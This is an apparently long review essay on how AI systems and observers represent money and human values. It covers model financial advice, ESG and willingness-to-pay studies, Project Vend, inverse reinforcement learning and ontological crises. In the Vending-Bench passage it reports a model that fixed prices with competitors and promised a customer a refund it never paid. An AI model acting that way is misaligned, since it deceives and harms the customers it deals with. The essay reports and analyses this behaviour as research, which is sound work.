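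The advice was conventional. It put nearly everyone into the stock market through diversified funds, reduced their share of stocks after age 45, and led virtually all of them to hold more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results. This advice treats money as a store of value, as the woman does. However, the study sorted investments into fixed income, diversified equity funds, individual stocks, and other risky assets such as gold and cryptocurrency. A broad sustainable fund would presumably count as a diversified equity fund, so these categories can't show whether the model favoured sustainable funds.

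GPT-5.2 departed from economic theory in how it treated savings once people had them. It recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss, even to people with enough cash to avoid them, and the withdrawals it recommended for retired people were too slow. A model that treated savings as something to keep rather than spend would give the same advice. But the recommended spending became smoother when a more structured prompt set out each person's finances and referred to planning over a lifetime. The model evidently had the relevant concept but did not always apply it, much as models can rate a word's emotional content yet leave it out of a list.

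The model also recommended more stocks to men than to women. Choukhmane and colleagues added labels such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical messages, and traced about a third of the difference to the label. The rest came from what men and women had written. A phrase about the user can therefore change what the model takes into account, even when the question stays the same.

An AI system's recommendation of a particular financial product is weak evidence that it has made any judgement about that product. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) examined 567,000 recommendations of stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies, savings products and portfolios, and found a clear bias towards specific products. A model might recommend a fund often because the fund appears often in its training text. If an assistant suggested a solar cooperative, the user would have to rule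 out this explanation before concluding that the suggestion reflected an ethical view.

### Surveys about ethical investing

Models lean more clearly towards sustainability when a question mentions it. Investors use the term ESG for a company's environmental, social and governance record. For *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, questions from two investor surveys and collected 100 answers to each question from each model. The first three rows below compare the models with professional fund managers, and the last three with American retail investors.

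| Question | Investors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of environmental and social performance among six sources of a company's value (1 is the most important) | 5.01 | 4.63 |
| Importance of greenhouse gas emissions to a company's value (0 to 4) | 2.50 | 3.41 |
| Would accept no loss of return to improve environmental and social performance | 33% | 0% |
| Expected annual return on an ESG portfolio | 5.20% | 6.60% |
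| Expected annual return on the whole US market | 7.13% | 6.80% |
| Main reason to invest in ESG is that it is "the right thing to do" | 24% | 61% |

These answers don't all have the same explanation. An expected return is a factual belief, so an adviser with purely financial aims would recommend more ESG funds if it overestimated their returns. The models had no returns of their own to give up, so their stated willingness to do so may not reflect a value. When they answered that ESG investing is the right thing to do, they could easily have been using a common phrase, since much of what companies and fund providers publish about ESG describes it that way.

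Li and Yu told each model to answer as a fund manager or a retail investor. When they removed that instruction for the ChatGPT models, the lean became stronger, so the role did not cause it. The questions may still have contributed, because most of them direct attention to sustainability.

Li and Yu also contrast the models' uniform answers with the wide disagreement among investors. Part of this uniformity comes from the settings, which they chose so that each model would give nearly the same answer every time. A hundred answers from one model are therefore like one investor filling in the survey a hundred times. The agreement among models from five companies is better evidence of a shared tendency.

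The lean towards environmental and social performance is weaker in newer models. GPT-3.5 gave it an average rank of 4.08, GPT-4 gave it 4.3, and GPT-5 gave it 5.23, where a lower number means more important. Fund managers gave it 5.01, so GPT-5 ranked it as slightly less important than they did. Li and Yu's broader conclusion that models are more favourable to ESG than investors holds for most of the models on this question, but not for GPT-5, the newest one from OpenAI.

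Li and Yu then looked for the same tendency in real work. They checked more than 36,000 reports by stock analysts from 2023 and 2024 with software that detects AI-written text. Reports with AI-written passages gave more space to ESG topics, and analysts who had started to use AI became more favourable to companies with high ESG scores. If the tools introduced those topics without being asked, this would resemble the solar-share assistant's behaviour. But the analysts decided when to adopt the tools and what to ask them, and some may have requested a paragraph on sustainability.

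### What models would pay for cleaner rivers

Economists value things that have no market price, such as a clean river, by how much people are willing to pay for them. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave a published American survey of this kind to six models. Each model advised a household of four and voted yes or no on a policy that would improve water quality in exchange for an annual tax for five years. The researchers varied the improvement, the region, the household's income and the tax, which ranged from $20 to $3,000, and collected 16,200 votes.

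The estimate depends on how quickly the share of yes votes falls as the tax *t* rises. The standard formula is

Pr(yes) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(α − β*t*))],

where α reflects the appeal of the policy and β the sensitivity to its cost. Half the votes are yes when α = β*t*, so the estimated willingness to pay is α/β.

For a household earning $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5 valued watershed improvements about four times as highly as people did, and GPT-5.6 Terra about six times as highly. The people surveyed would pay an average of $316 a year for a one-level improvement in their local watershed, while the estimate for Sonnet 5 was $1,155. Both models voted yes less often as the tax rose, valued a distant watershed less than a local one and valued improvements more at higher incomes. These patterns make incompetence a less likely explanation for the models' high figures, though Alexander and Kling note that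 a simple rule, such as a fixed share of income reduced for distance, could also pass their tests.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave much stranger answers. In the first round it voted yes all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. In an earlier test, the researchers had asked it for the highest tax a household earning $100,000 should accept, and its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. A model that sets a limit of $1,650 and then accepts $3,000 for a poorer household does not value clean water consistently. It may just have tended to say yes. Alexander and Kling plan to swap the order of the two options, which would help check this.

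The formula also shows why a high willingness to pay for nature need not reflect a high regard for it. Suppose α is 2 and β is 0.002 per dollar, which gives a value of $1,000. An adviser that found the river just as appealing but was half as sensitive to cost would value it at $2,000. The same adviser would also overpay for a hotel room with a sea view. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used a related method on travel choices. They found that the models' choices generally implied a higher willingness to pay than people's did, although particular prompts could shift the figures. If models also overpay for travel, some of their apparent concern for rivers may be a weak response to price, which could affect anything an assistant buys with a user's savings.

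A broader comparison points in the same direction as the river survey. In *Does artificial intelligence care about nature more than we do?*, Jaung summarises the results of giving three open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, choice experiments from 21 countries. In these experiments, people choose between packages with different features and costs. The models valued nature more highly than people did, and the gap was widest in Western countries. They gave particular weight to nature that nobody uses, such as a forest valued because it exists or because later generations will inherit it. The packages already described these benefits, so the difference lies in how much weight the models gave them rather than in whether they thought of them. Jaung's summary doesn't give the size of the gap.

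Other models have expressed green attitudes without putting a high price on pollution. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, gave 31 models questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes. Nineteen models scored greener than the average German on both emotional concern and considered opinion, although most models were within the normal range of human answers. The researchers also asked what it should cost to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide. Most models answered between €50 and €200, well below the German Environment Agency's damage estimate of €300.

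The models' willingness to pay was only weakly related to their attitudes. A strong environmental value would probably have affected both, so the weak relationship suggests that some of the green opinions are just a way of talking. Kunkel and colleagues are cautious about this result because the models may not have understood the numerical questions. They also found that models changed their attitudes when users described themselves, for instance as a chief financial officer. Across six professional roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved by an average of 1.93 points on a map whose two axes run from 0 to 10, and GPT-5.2 by 0.74. An assistant has good reason to adapt to its user, but opinions that change this easily are poor evidence of a fixed value.

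### Exchange rates between money and lives

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, makes a stronger claim than any of these studies. It argues that language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data. The researchers had models choose between outcomes and used the choices to calculate a utility for each outcome, a number that represents how strongly the model favours it. They then compared the utilities of different amounts of goods to work out exchange rates between them.

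An invented example shows how this works and why the results can be fragile. Suppose a model's choices imply a utility of 0.5 × ln(*m*) for a gift of *m* dollars to charity, where ln is the natural logarithm, and a utility of 7 for saving a stranger's life. The two are equal when ln(*m*) is 14, or *m* is about $1.2 million. If a change of wording raised the utility of saving the life by a seventh, from 7 to 8, the matching sum would rise more than sevenfold, to about $8.9 million.

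Changes of wording have large effects on models' answers about money. Kunkel and colleagues found that a model's proposed spending on ecosystems could vary by orders of magnitude depending on whether they asked for it in billions or trillions. In Alexander and Kling's study, letting Haiku and GPT-4o reason before naming a maximum tax multiplied their answers by 2.8 and 2.3, respectively. Neither study tested the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering*, so neither refutes them, but both give reason to check that such a rate stays about the same when the wording and units change before treating it as a measure of what the model values.

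Coherent choices would be evidence that a model is not simply incompetent, because random answers would contradict each other. But they would not show whether the model has values or only a consistent way of speaking. Taboo trade-offs, such as putting a price on a life, also provoke refusals, which a test that requires a choice cannot record.

### Running a shop

In all of these studies, the model neither earned nor spent anything, but Project Vend gave a model a real business to run. Anthropic, Claude's developer, set up the project in 2025 with Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Under the nickname Claudius, it researched products, set prices, ordered stock and talked to customers through the company's messaging system. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes Claude's instructions, which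 told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Money was therefore both a score to increase and a constraint to respect.

Claudius often treated money as a way to do customers favours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that it gave discounts and sold goods below cost. Anthropic says employees goaded it into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The shop lost money over time.

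The discounts are unlikely to reflect a different concept of money. Claudius set prices and took payments in the ordinary way, and nothing suggests that it misunderstood what a loss was. Preference training may be a better explanation, because it rewards answers that people like, and a customer who asks for a discount will like getting one. That would make the discounts a trained habit, though it is hard to say when such a habit becomes a value. Sales below cost may come from the same habit if a customer pressed for the low price, but if Claudius set the price without checking what the item had cost, the sale was a mistake in running the shop.

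The second phase of the project partly tests these explanations. Anthropic and Andon Labs put a second AI agent, called Seymour Cash, above Claudius as chief executive, to set business goals and approve strategies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways fell by half, and the shop began to make money. A shopkeeper with no concept of profit would probably not have responded so well to a manager who asked for it. The improvement is consistent with a habit that supervision can restrain, but the new manager may not have caused it, because the companies made other changes at the same time, including an upgrade.

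Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business that scores a model on how much money it has at the end. In February 2026, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, had agreed prices with competitors and promised a customer a refund it never paid. The model treated money purely as a score. Fixing prices requires a good understanding of profit, so incompetence and a different concept of money are unlikely explanations. The model may have given little weight to honest dealing, followed its instructions too literally, or treated the simulation as a game in which nobody could lose real money.

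### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A direct test of the solar-share case would have to keep the environment and ethics out of both the request and the options. A researcher might give an assistant the message "I have $10,000, put it to good use" and a list of ten savings products, described only by return, risk and date of access. Links would lead to further details, some about emissions or labour conditions and others about neutral facts such as the provider's age or its app's rating. The links the assistant opened would show which attributes it considered relevant before anyone suggested them.

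The researchers would then run four checks:

- **Price.** They would vary how much return the user loses by choosing a greener product, and how much she loses by choosing one with a better app. An assistant that overpays for both has a weak response to price and no special concern for the environment.
- **Inferior products.** A few products would be worse than another on the list in every respect, including their emissions. Choosing one of these would be a plain error.
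- **Prediction.** The assistant would predict what particular users would call a good use, the same check that applied to the woman and her roof.
- **Advice and action.** In half the trials the assistant would write advice, and in the other half it would place an order from a test account.

In some trials, the user would also mention the roof and its date. Each explanation predicts a different set of results.

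| Explanation | Inferior products | Predictions of users' choices | Advice and orders | After hearing about the roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different concept | avoids them | wrong in a consistent direction | both favour green products | may still count a green product as the good use |
| Different values | avoids them | mostly right | both favour green products | still gives up some return or access |
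| Manner of speaking | avoids them | mostly right | advice dwells on emissions, orders do not | orders suit the roof |
| Incompetence | sometimes chooses them | wrong in no consistent direction | differ without a pattern | errors continue |

Sample size matters because models' answers vary. Alexander and Kling took ten votes at each tax level, which gives a standard error of about 0.15 for a share near one half. Four hundred trials per condition would reduce it to 0.025. The researchers should spread those trials over about forty wordings, since replies to one wording would be weak evidence about replies to any other, and shuffle the products each time. They could also record their predictions before collecting the results, as Alexander and Kling did.

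*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites simulations in which changing a product's price also changed what a model assumed about details the prompt left out, including the prices of competing products. Similarly, an assistant might take a greener product's lower return as a sign that its provider is safer, and choose the product for that reason. The descriptions would therefore need to state how safe each product is, and the researchers should ask the assistant afterwards what else it assumed.

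Different values and a trained manner of speaking would be the hardest pair to tell apart, because training can shape what a model orders as well as what it writes. If the assistant kept buying greener products after the woman had explained about her roof, whatever it wrote, the distinction would matter little to her, because she would still be short of money when the builder arrived.

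## How a misread concept leads an AI to misread what people value

People rarely say how much they would pay for a shorter or cleaner journey, so an AI system that books travel or recommends products may have to estimate this from what they do. Most formal methods for doing so assume that the person understood her options accurately when she planned. If she overlooked something, the system can mistake her oversight for a preference.

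### From behaviour to values

The main method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, which is a number for each outcome, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. The reward for chess is obvious, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but nobody knows exactly what the reward for scrambling an egg should be. In 2000, Ng and Russell proposed working backwards by watching someone do the task and looking for a reward that would make her behaviour sensible. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

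The method represents a task as a set of states (such as places in a city) and actions (such as turning left). The dynamics, *T*, give the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. The reward, *R*, gives the value of each step. A discount rate, *γ*, makes later rewards count for less, so that with *γ* = 0.9 a reward one step away counts for 90% of an immediate one. The observer sees a series of states and actions, *ζ*, and calculates

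*P*(*R* | *ζ*) = *P*(*ζ* | *R*) *P*(*R*) / *P*(*ζ*).

A reward is more probable if it was plausible to begin with and if someone who had it would probably have behaved as the observed person did. Dividing by *P*(*ζ*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To find *P*(*ζ* | *R*), the observer works out how a person with reward *R* would act, allowing for some mistakes, and multiplies the probabilities of the observed person's actions.

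That calculation normally uses the real dynamics, which assumes that the person knows how the world works. Economists make the same assumption and call it rational expectations. It also matters for language models because their training uses reward models, which score their answers. Developers build reward models from human choices and other behaviour, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats them as a practical form of this inference.

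### Inferring what the person took into account

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, drop the assumption that the person plans with the real dynamics. They give the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes she knows what the lane is for might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. To avoid such mistakes, their observer infers her reward together with her construal, the simplified picture she plans with:

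*P*(*R*, *T̃* | *ζ*) = *P*(*ζ* | *R*, *T̃*) *P*(*R*, *T̃*) / *P*(*ζ*).

Here *T̃* stands for the dynamics as she pictures them. The formula gives the probability that she has a certain reward and a certain construal, given what she did. A pair becomes more probable if someone with that reward, planning with that construal, would have acted as she did. To infer her values alone, the observer adds up, for each reward, the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it.

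The researchers illustrate the difference with Alice, who wants a cup of coffee. She much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know about this route, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer that infers only her reward assumes she knew she could reach the bakery, and so concludes that she prefers fast food.

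Rane and colleagues turned the story into three mazes. Dark blue blocks stood for locked buildings, and light blue "notches" in them stood for unlocked ones. A pink goal represented the bakery and a yellow goal the restaurant. The simulated walker either used the notches or treated every block as solid, and preferred either the pink or the yellow goal. These four combinations produced 12 routes across the three mazes.

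The two observers did about equally well when the walker understood the notches. The walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches reached pink in only one of the three mazes. The reward-only observer confidently concluded that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint observer correctly inferred a preference for pink.

The joint observer succeeded because one of the mazes had an open path to the pink goal. The walker took that path, which a walker who preferred yellow would have been unlikely to do. Assuming that the walker missed the notches explained the other two routes. Without that maze, the joint observer would have had much less evidence.

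### What people infer from the same routes

Rane and colleagues then showed the routes to 100 people, who answered two true-or-false questions about each walker: whether the walker realised that the notches were passable, and whether the walker preferred pink to yellow.

| Walker | Participants who inferred the preference correctly |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Ignores notches, prefers pink | 70% |
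| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Ignores notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

Most participants therefore got the hard case right, although 30% made the same mistake as the reward-only observer. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) also compare the two walkers who ignored the notches. The number of participants who inferred a preference for pink differed significantly between the two walkers, as the joint model predicts.

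Across the four scenarios, people's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint observer's conclusions and at 0.757 with the reward-only observer's. Each correlation rests on only four points, so the difference between them is weak evidence by itself. The 70% figure is more informative because the reward-only observer gave the opposite answer in that scenario.

The instructions also helped the participants by explaining that a goal might seem inaccessible to someone who wasn't paying attention to notches, and that each person would choose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The study shows that most people can use this information to work out what someone wants, but not how often they would think of it unprompted.

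It is also unclear whether Alice's concept differs from the observer's. If a friend told her which building was open, she would walk to the bakery, so by the checks applied to the $10,000 request, she is missing a fact. Rane and colleagues use "concept" more broadly, to include whatever features a person uses to interpret a problem. Their experiment supports the claim that an observer must know what a person took into account, but it is only indirect evidence for the wider claim that concepts come before values.

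### How large the error could be

Rane and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on the damage. Suppose one system learns how to act from an observer that models the construal, and another learns from an observer that doesn't. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the total discounted rewards that the two systems earn on the real task, then

|*V*₁ − *V*₂| ≤ [*γ*|*R*|max / (1 − *γ*)²] × *D*.

|*R*|max is the largest reward available in one step, ignoring its sign. *D* is the largest difference between the true and the construed dynamics. To find it, one takes each action in each state, adds up the absolute differences between the true and the imagined probabilities of its outcomes, and keeps the largest total. If a person thinks an action has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure, and the real figures are 90% and 10%, the total for that action is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

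With *γ* = 0.9, |*R*|max = 1 and *D* = 0.2, the bound is 0.9/0.01 × 0.2 = 18. A reward of 1 at every step would add up to 10 after discounting, and a reward of −1 to −10, so no two systems can differ by more than 20. The bound therefore allows almost the worst possible error even when the dynamics differ only slightly. It is only an upper limit, though, and the actual error may be far smaller, or zero.

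Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) present this bound in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* and call it tight. In their supporting example, however, the gap is *γ*/(1 − *γ*) times the difference in dynamics. With the same numbers, the gap is 1.8, a tenth of the bound.

The bound is also too loose to be useful for Alice. She pictures a building as solid when she could walk through it, so her imagined outcome and the real one don't overlap, and *D* reaches its maximum of 2. That makes the bound 180, although the two systems can differ by at most 20. The settings also differ, because Viano and colleagues studied a demonstrator whose environment really differs from the learner's, whereas Alice acts in the same city as everyone else and only pictures it differently.

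### A cheap flight and a cleaner train

The same mistake could arise with money. In a hypothetical example, a man buys a $60 flight when a $90 train would have produced lower emissions. Two observers want to know whether he cares enough about emissions to pay the extra $30. Both start with a 50% probability that he does and assume that he picks his best option 90% of the time.

The reward-only observer takes for granted that he considered emissions. A man who cares would then buy the flight only by mistake, 10% of the time, while a man who doesn't care would buy it 90% of the time. After one flight, the probability that he cares is

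(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%.

The joint observer assigns a 70% probability that his construal leaves out emissions, whether or not he cares about them. This gives four possibilities, because he may or may not care about emissions and his construal may or may not include them.

| Cares enough to pay $30? | Emissions in his construal? | Probability before | Chance of buying the flight | Probability after one flight |
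|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 10% | 2% |
| Yes | No | 35% | 90% | 40% |
| No | Yes | 15% | 90% | 17% |
| No | No | 35% | 90% | 40% |

The first two rows add up to about 42%, so the joint observer has learned only a little about the man's values. If he buys a second flight on the same terms, the reward-only observer's estimate that he cares falls to about 1%. The joint observer's estimate falls to 41% and stays close to that however many more flights he buys. If the man does care, more data makes the reward-only observer more confident in a false conclusion.

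The false conclusion might go unnoticed for a long time because it correctly predicts his next flight. Rawat and Rust describe the general problem that two rewards can explain behaviour equally well in one environment and predict different behaviour in another. Here the difference would appear if the booking site began to display emissions, or if an assistant that already had the emissions figures began to book his trips.

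The joint observer's caution also has a drawback. If the man doesn't care about emissions, the reward-only observer reaches the right answer after two flights, and the joint observer never does. The example also assumes that his construal stays the same. If he instead had a separate 30% chance of thinking about emissions on each trip, ten flights in a row would be evidence of indifference, and the joint observer's estimate that he cares would fall to about 4%.

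### Ignorance and indifference

A man who never thinks of emissions will choose the same flights whether or not he would care about them. His choice of flights can't change the relative probability of these two possibilities, so the joint observer's final estimate depends on its starting assumptions. If it had begun with a 20% chance that emissions were missing from his construal, it would have settled near 17% instead of 41%. Someone has to choose that starting probability, and more data from the same kind of purchase will never correct it.

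Someone also has to list the possible construals. The man may not have known that the train had a sleeping car, or may have wrongly believed that his employer reimbursed only flights. If the list covers only emissions, the observer will attribute every odd purchase to the man's awareness of emissions or his concern about them. Rane and colleagues knew which features mattered in their maze because they had built it. They acknowledge that real settings have countless more features, and that a hard-coded list like theirs would clearly be insufficient there.

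*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) limits a language model's reward to a short list of named features that a practitioner chooses, so that people can inspect what the model is learning to pursue. But a consideration left off the list has no weight of its own in the reward.

Inferring several things about a person at once can require more information than their behaviour provides. By Rawat and Rust's formula, a general model of someone's rewards, beliefs and discount rate has 431 unknowns for a task with 10 states and 4 actions, but a complete record of the person's behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers. Researchers can recover beliefs and rewards separately only by adding assumptions or by observing the person in different circumstances.

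If we can assume we know what people want, their choices can help us infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study that assumed tennis players serve to win the game, and used this to infer what professional players believed about their chances with different serves. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that inferring rewards from behaviour can be highly brittle when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong. It also describes earlier work that learned about people's beliefs and mistakes from tasks with known rewards. Spending is seldom such a task, because people want different things from their money.

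Watching a person in different circumstances can help an observer infer an unknown reward. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can recover rewards, up to a constant, by watching the same agent in two environments whose dynamics differ enough. In the flight example, the booking site could show the emissions of both trips in large type. If the man then took the train, the joint observer's estimate of the probability that he cares about emissions would rise from 42% to 87%. If he still flew, it would fall to about 8%. The reward-only observer would learn nothing from the label itself, since it assumed he already knew the figures. After two ordinary flights and one train journey, it would put the probability at only 10%.

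### Attention in robots and drivers

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested a version of this remedy on a robot arm. A person guides the arm to show it how to carry a coffee cup across a table, keeping the cup upright, but passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not mind how close the cup comes, or she may have been concentrating on the coffee. In their model, the probability of a movement *τ* is

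*P*(*τ*) ∝ exp(Σᵢ *β*ᵢ*θ*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ(*τ*)),

where *φ*ᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, *θ*ᵢ is how much she values it and *β*ᵢ is how much attention she pays to it. Value and attention appear only as a product. If her attention is zero, every possible value fits her movements equally well.

One robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names one that it is uncertain about, and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. In a study with 12 people, this improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first acted out what it had learned.

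These effects are small, and the improvement was for a version of the method that gives extra weight to the named feature. The study shows that directing attention can produce better demonstrations. But the researchers told every participant to care about all four features of the task, so no one was truly indifferent and the study couldn't test whether the robot would recognise indifference.

Richer behaviour sometimes reveals what a person overlooked, without anyone having to ask them. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver that habitually ignored ice, then tried to explain 100 of its drives by reward alone. The reward-only model could add a bonus for driving on ice, adjust the driver's error rate and change how much the driver cared about the future. Even the best fit drove more erratically than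 the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also largely avoided the second of two ice patches, although the original had crossed both about equally often. Unlike the man's flights, which fit a false reward perfectly, the drives fit poorly, and a poor fit like this can warn an observer that its model is missing something.

The researchers also inferred such habits in a more realistic simulator, using ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. They created 215 simulated drivers with different habits of attention and reliably recovered each driver's habits from about 12 minutes of driving. However, the method was given the drivers' true reward and a fixed list of possible habits, and Banerjee and colleagues have yet to validate it on human drivers. They leave inferring reward and attention together to future work. A year later, *MA-UITD* (2026), a paper on inferring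 the rewards of several interacting agents, still lists inferring beliefs and rewards together as an important next step.

More data can still help when beliefs are wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) added errors of different sizes to the beliefs used in a simulated task with 20 states and 5 actions. Larger errors generally made the estimated reward worse, but more feedback still improved it. Data helps when it can distinguish between the possible explanations, which the flights could not do. Even with an accurate account of someone's beliefs, some ambiguity about their values can remain, as *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) finds.

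### Wanting money and wanting what it buys

People value money mostly for what they expect to do with it, but a record of their choices may not show whether they want the money itself or what it will buy. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning usually represents what a person values without representing why. If the woman with the leaking roof is pleased each time her savings grow, a system might infer that she values a high balance for its own sake. It would then advise her to keep the money when the builder's bill arrived.

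*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a constructed example in which a person judges each situation partly by what it will lead to, and a standard algorithm treats those judgements as rewards. The system that best pursues the learned reward then does very badly by the person's real reward. Even a slight confusion of means with ends can be enough to cause this. GPT-5.2's advice to make needless spending cuts after a job loss looks a little like this confusion, although nobody has shown that the confusion caused it.

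*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates what a person means by a value from how much they care about it compared with other values. It represents the meaning of a label such as "efficiency" as a function that scores each option. One traveller's function might give higher scores to shorter trips, while another's might give higher scores to trips that cost less per mile. If both put efficiency first and one takes the fast train while the other takes the overnight bus, a model with a single fixed meaning of efficiency would infer that one of them doesn't care about it. This example is closer to conceptual misalignment than Alice's maze, because the two travellers could know all the same facts and still use the word differently.

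## Finding a human concept inside an AI's model of the world

In the maze experiment, the observer and the walker both described the world in terms of blocks, notches and goals. A system that learns its own model of the world may use different terms from the people who gave it a goal. It then has to find the part of its model that matches what they meant, and the wording of the goal may not be enough to identify it.

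### Translating a goal into a new ontology

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it replaces its ontology and its old goal may no longer make sense. He imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which classical physics explains by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model with no atoms in it, the goal no longer refers to anything.

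His solution is to translate each new state into the old ontology and apply the old goal there. A map, *φ*, gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the value of a new state is the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities. A second map, *φ*⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones, though it need not be an exact inverse. The agent chooses the pair of maps that lets each model stand in for the other as well as possible. It does this by minimising

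Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ*) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ *φT*₁ˣ*φ*⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*φ*⁻¹).

The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. *T*ˣ holds the probabilities that action *x* leads from one state to another, and *A* holds the probabilities of what the agent will observe in each state. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

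De Blanc tested this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor of four cells and whose goal is to be in the cell at the right-hand end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second cell with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle cell almost evenly between the old second cell (probability 0.503) and the old third (0.496). As hoped, the right-hand end kept a value of 1 and every other cell got 0.

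The example works because the goal is an end cell. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second of the four cells, the same map would have given the new second cell a value of 1 and the middle cell 0.503, though nobody had decided that the middle cell was half as good. De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it, but by his own figures the middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time. The search also found several competing solutions. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

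### What "dollar" could mean after August 1971

The meaning of the dollar changed in a similar way in 1971. Under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, foreign governments could exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. President Nixon ended this arrangement on 15 August. As Ghizoni explains in *Nixon Ends Convertibility of U.S. Dollars to Gold and Announces Wage/Price Controls*, the international monetary system became in effect a fiat one, meaning that its money no longer came with a promise to exchange it for gold.

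Suppose a foreign central bank had instructed an AI agent to hold $35 million, and the agent understood a dollar as a claim on 1/35 of an ounce of gold. Before the announcement, its holdings were worth a million ounces. Afterwards, nothing it could hold fitted that definition, and "dollar" could mean several things.

| What "dollar" now refers to | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A claim on 1/35 of an ounce of gold, as before | Rates all holdings as equally worthless, or acts on the slim chance that someone will still redeem dollars |
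| 1/35 of an ounce of gold | Tries to buy a million ounces, which costs more than $35 million if the market price is above $35 |
| The currency that the United States issues | Keeps the $35 million |
| What a dollar could buy in August 1971 | Moves into assets that keep up with prices |
| Whatever central banks accept from one another | Keeps the dollars until other central banks start to prefer something else |

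The difference between the third and fourth readings grows with time. Ghizoni puts American inflation at 5.4% by the end of the 1969–70 recession. At that rate, cash earning no interest would lose half its purchasing power in about 13 years.

De Blanc's method handles this case badly. In an invented model with only two states, holding dollars and holding gold, the agent can either wait or try to redeem its dollars. The old model predicts with certainty that redeeming dollars produces gold, but in the new model the agent still has dollars afterwards. If the agent translates dollars as dollars and gold as gold, the old model gives zero probability to what now happens, which makes the divergence infinite. The method can avoid this only by counting a dollar partly as gold, which matches none of the readings in the table.

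A human reserve manager would ask what the bank needs its dollars for. Purchasing power matters if the bank will use them to pay for next year's imports, but if it must settle debts in dollars, it needs the currency itself. The agent's definition doesn't include either purpose.

### Why diamond looked like an easier goal

Money may seem an unfair test because people disagree about what it is. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) chose a goal with a precise physical definition. He asked how to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is one with six protons in its nucleus. If this goal is still hard to specify, the complexity of human values can't be the only obstacle.

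Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two obstacles. The programmers may be wrong about what the universe consists of, or they may know what diamond is but be unable to find it in the program's model.

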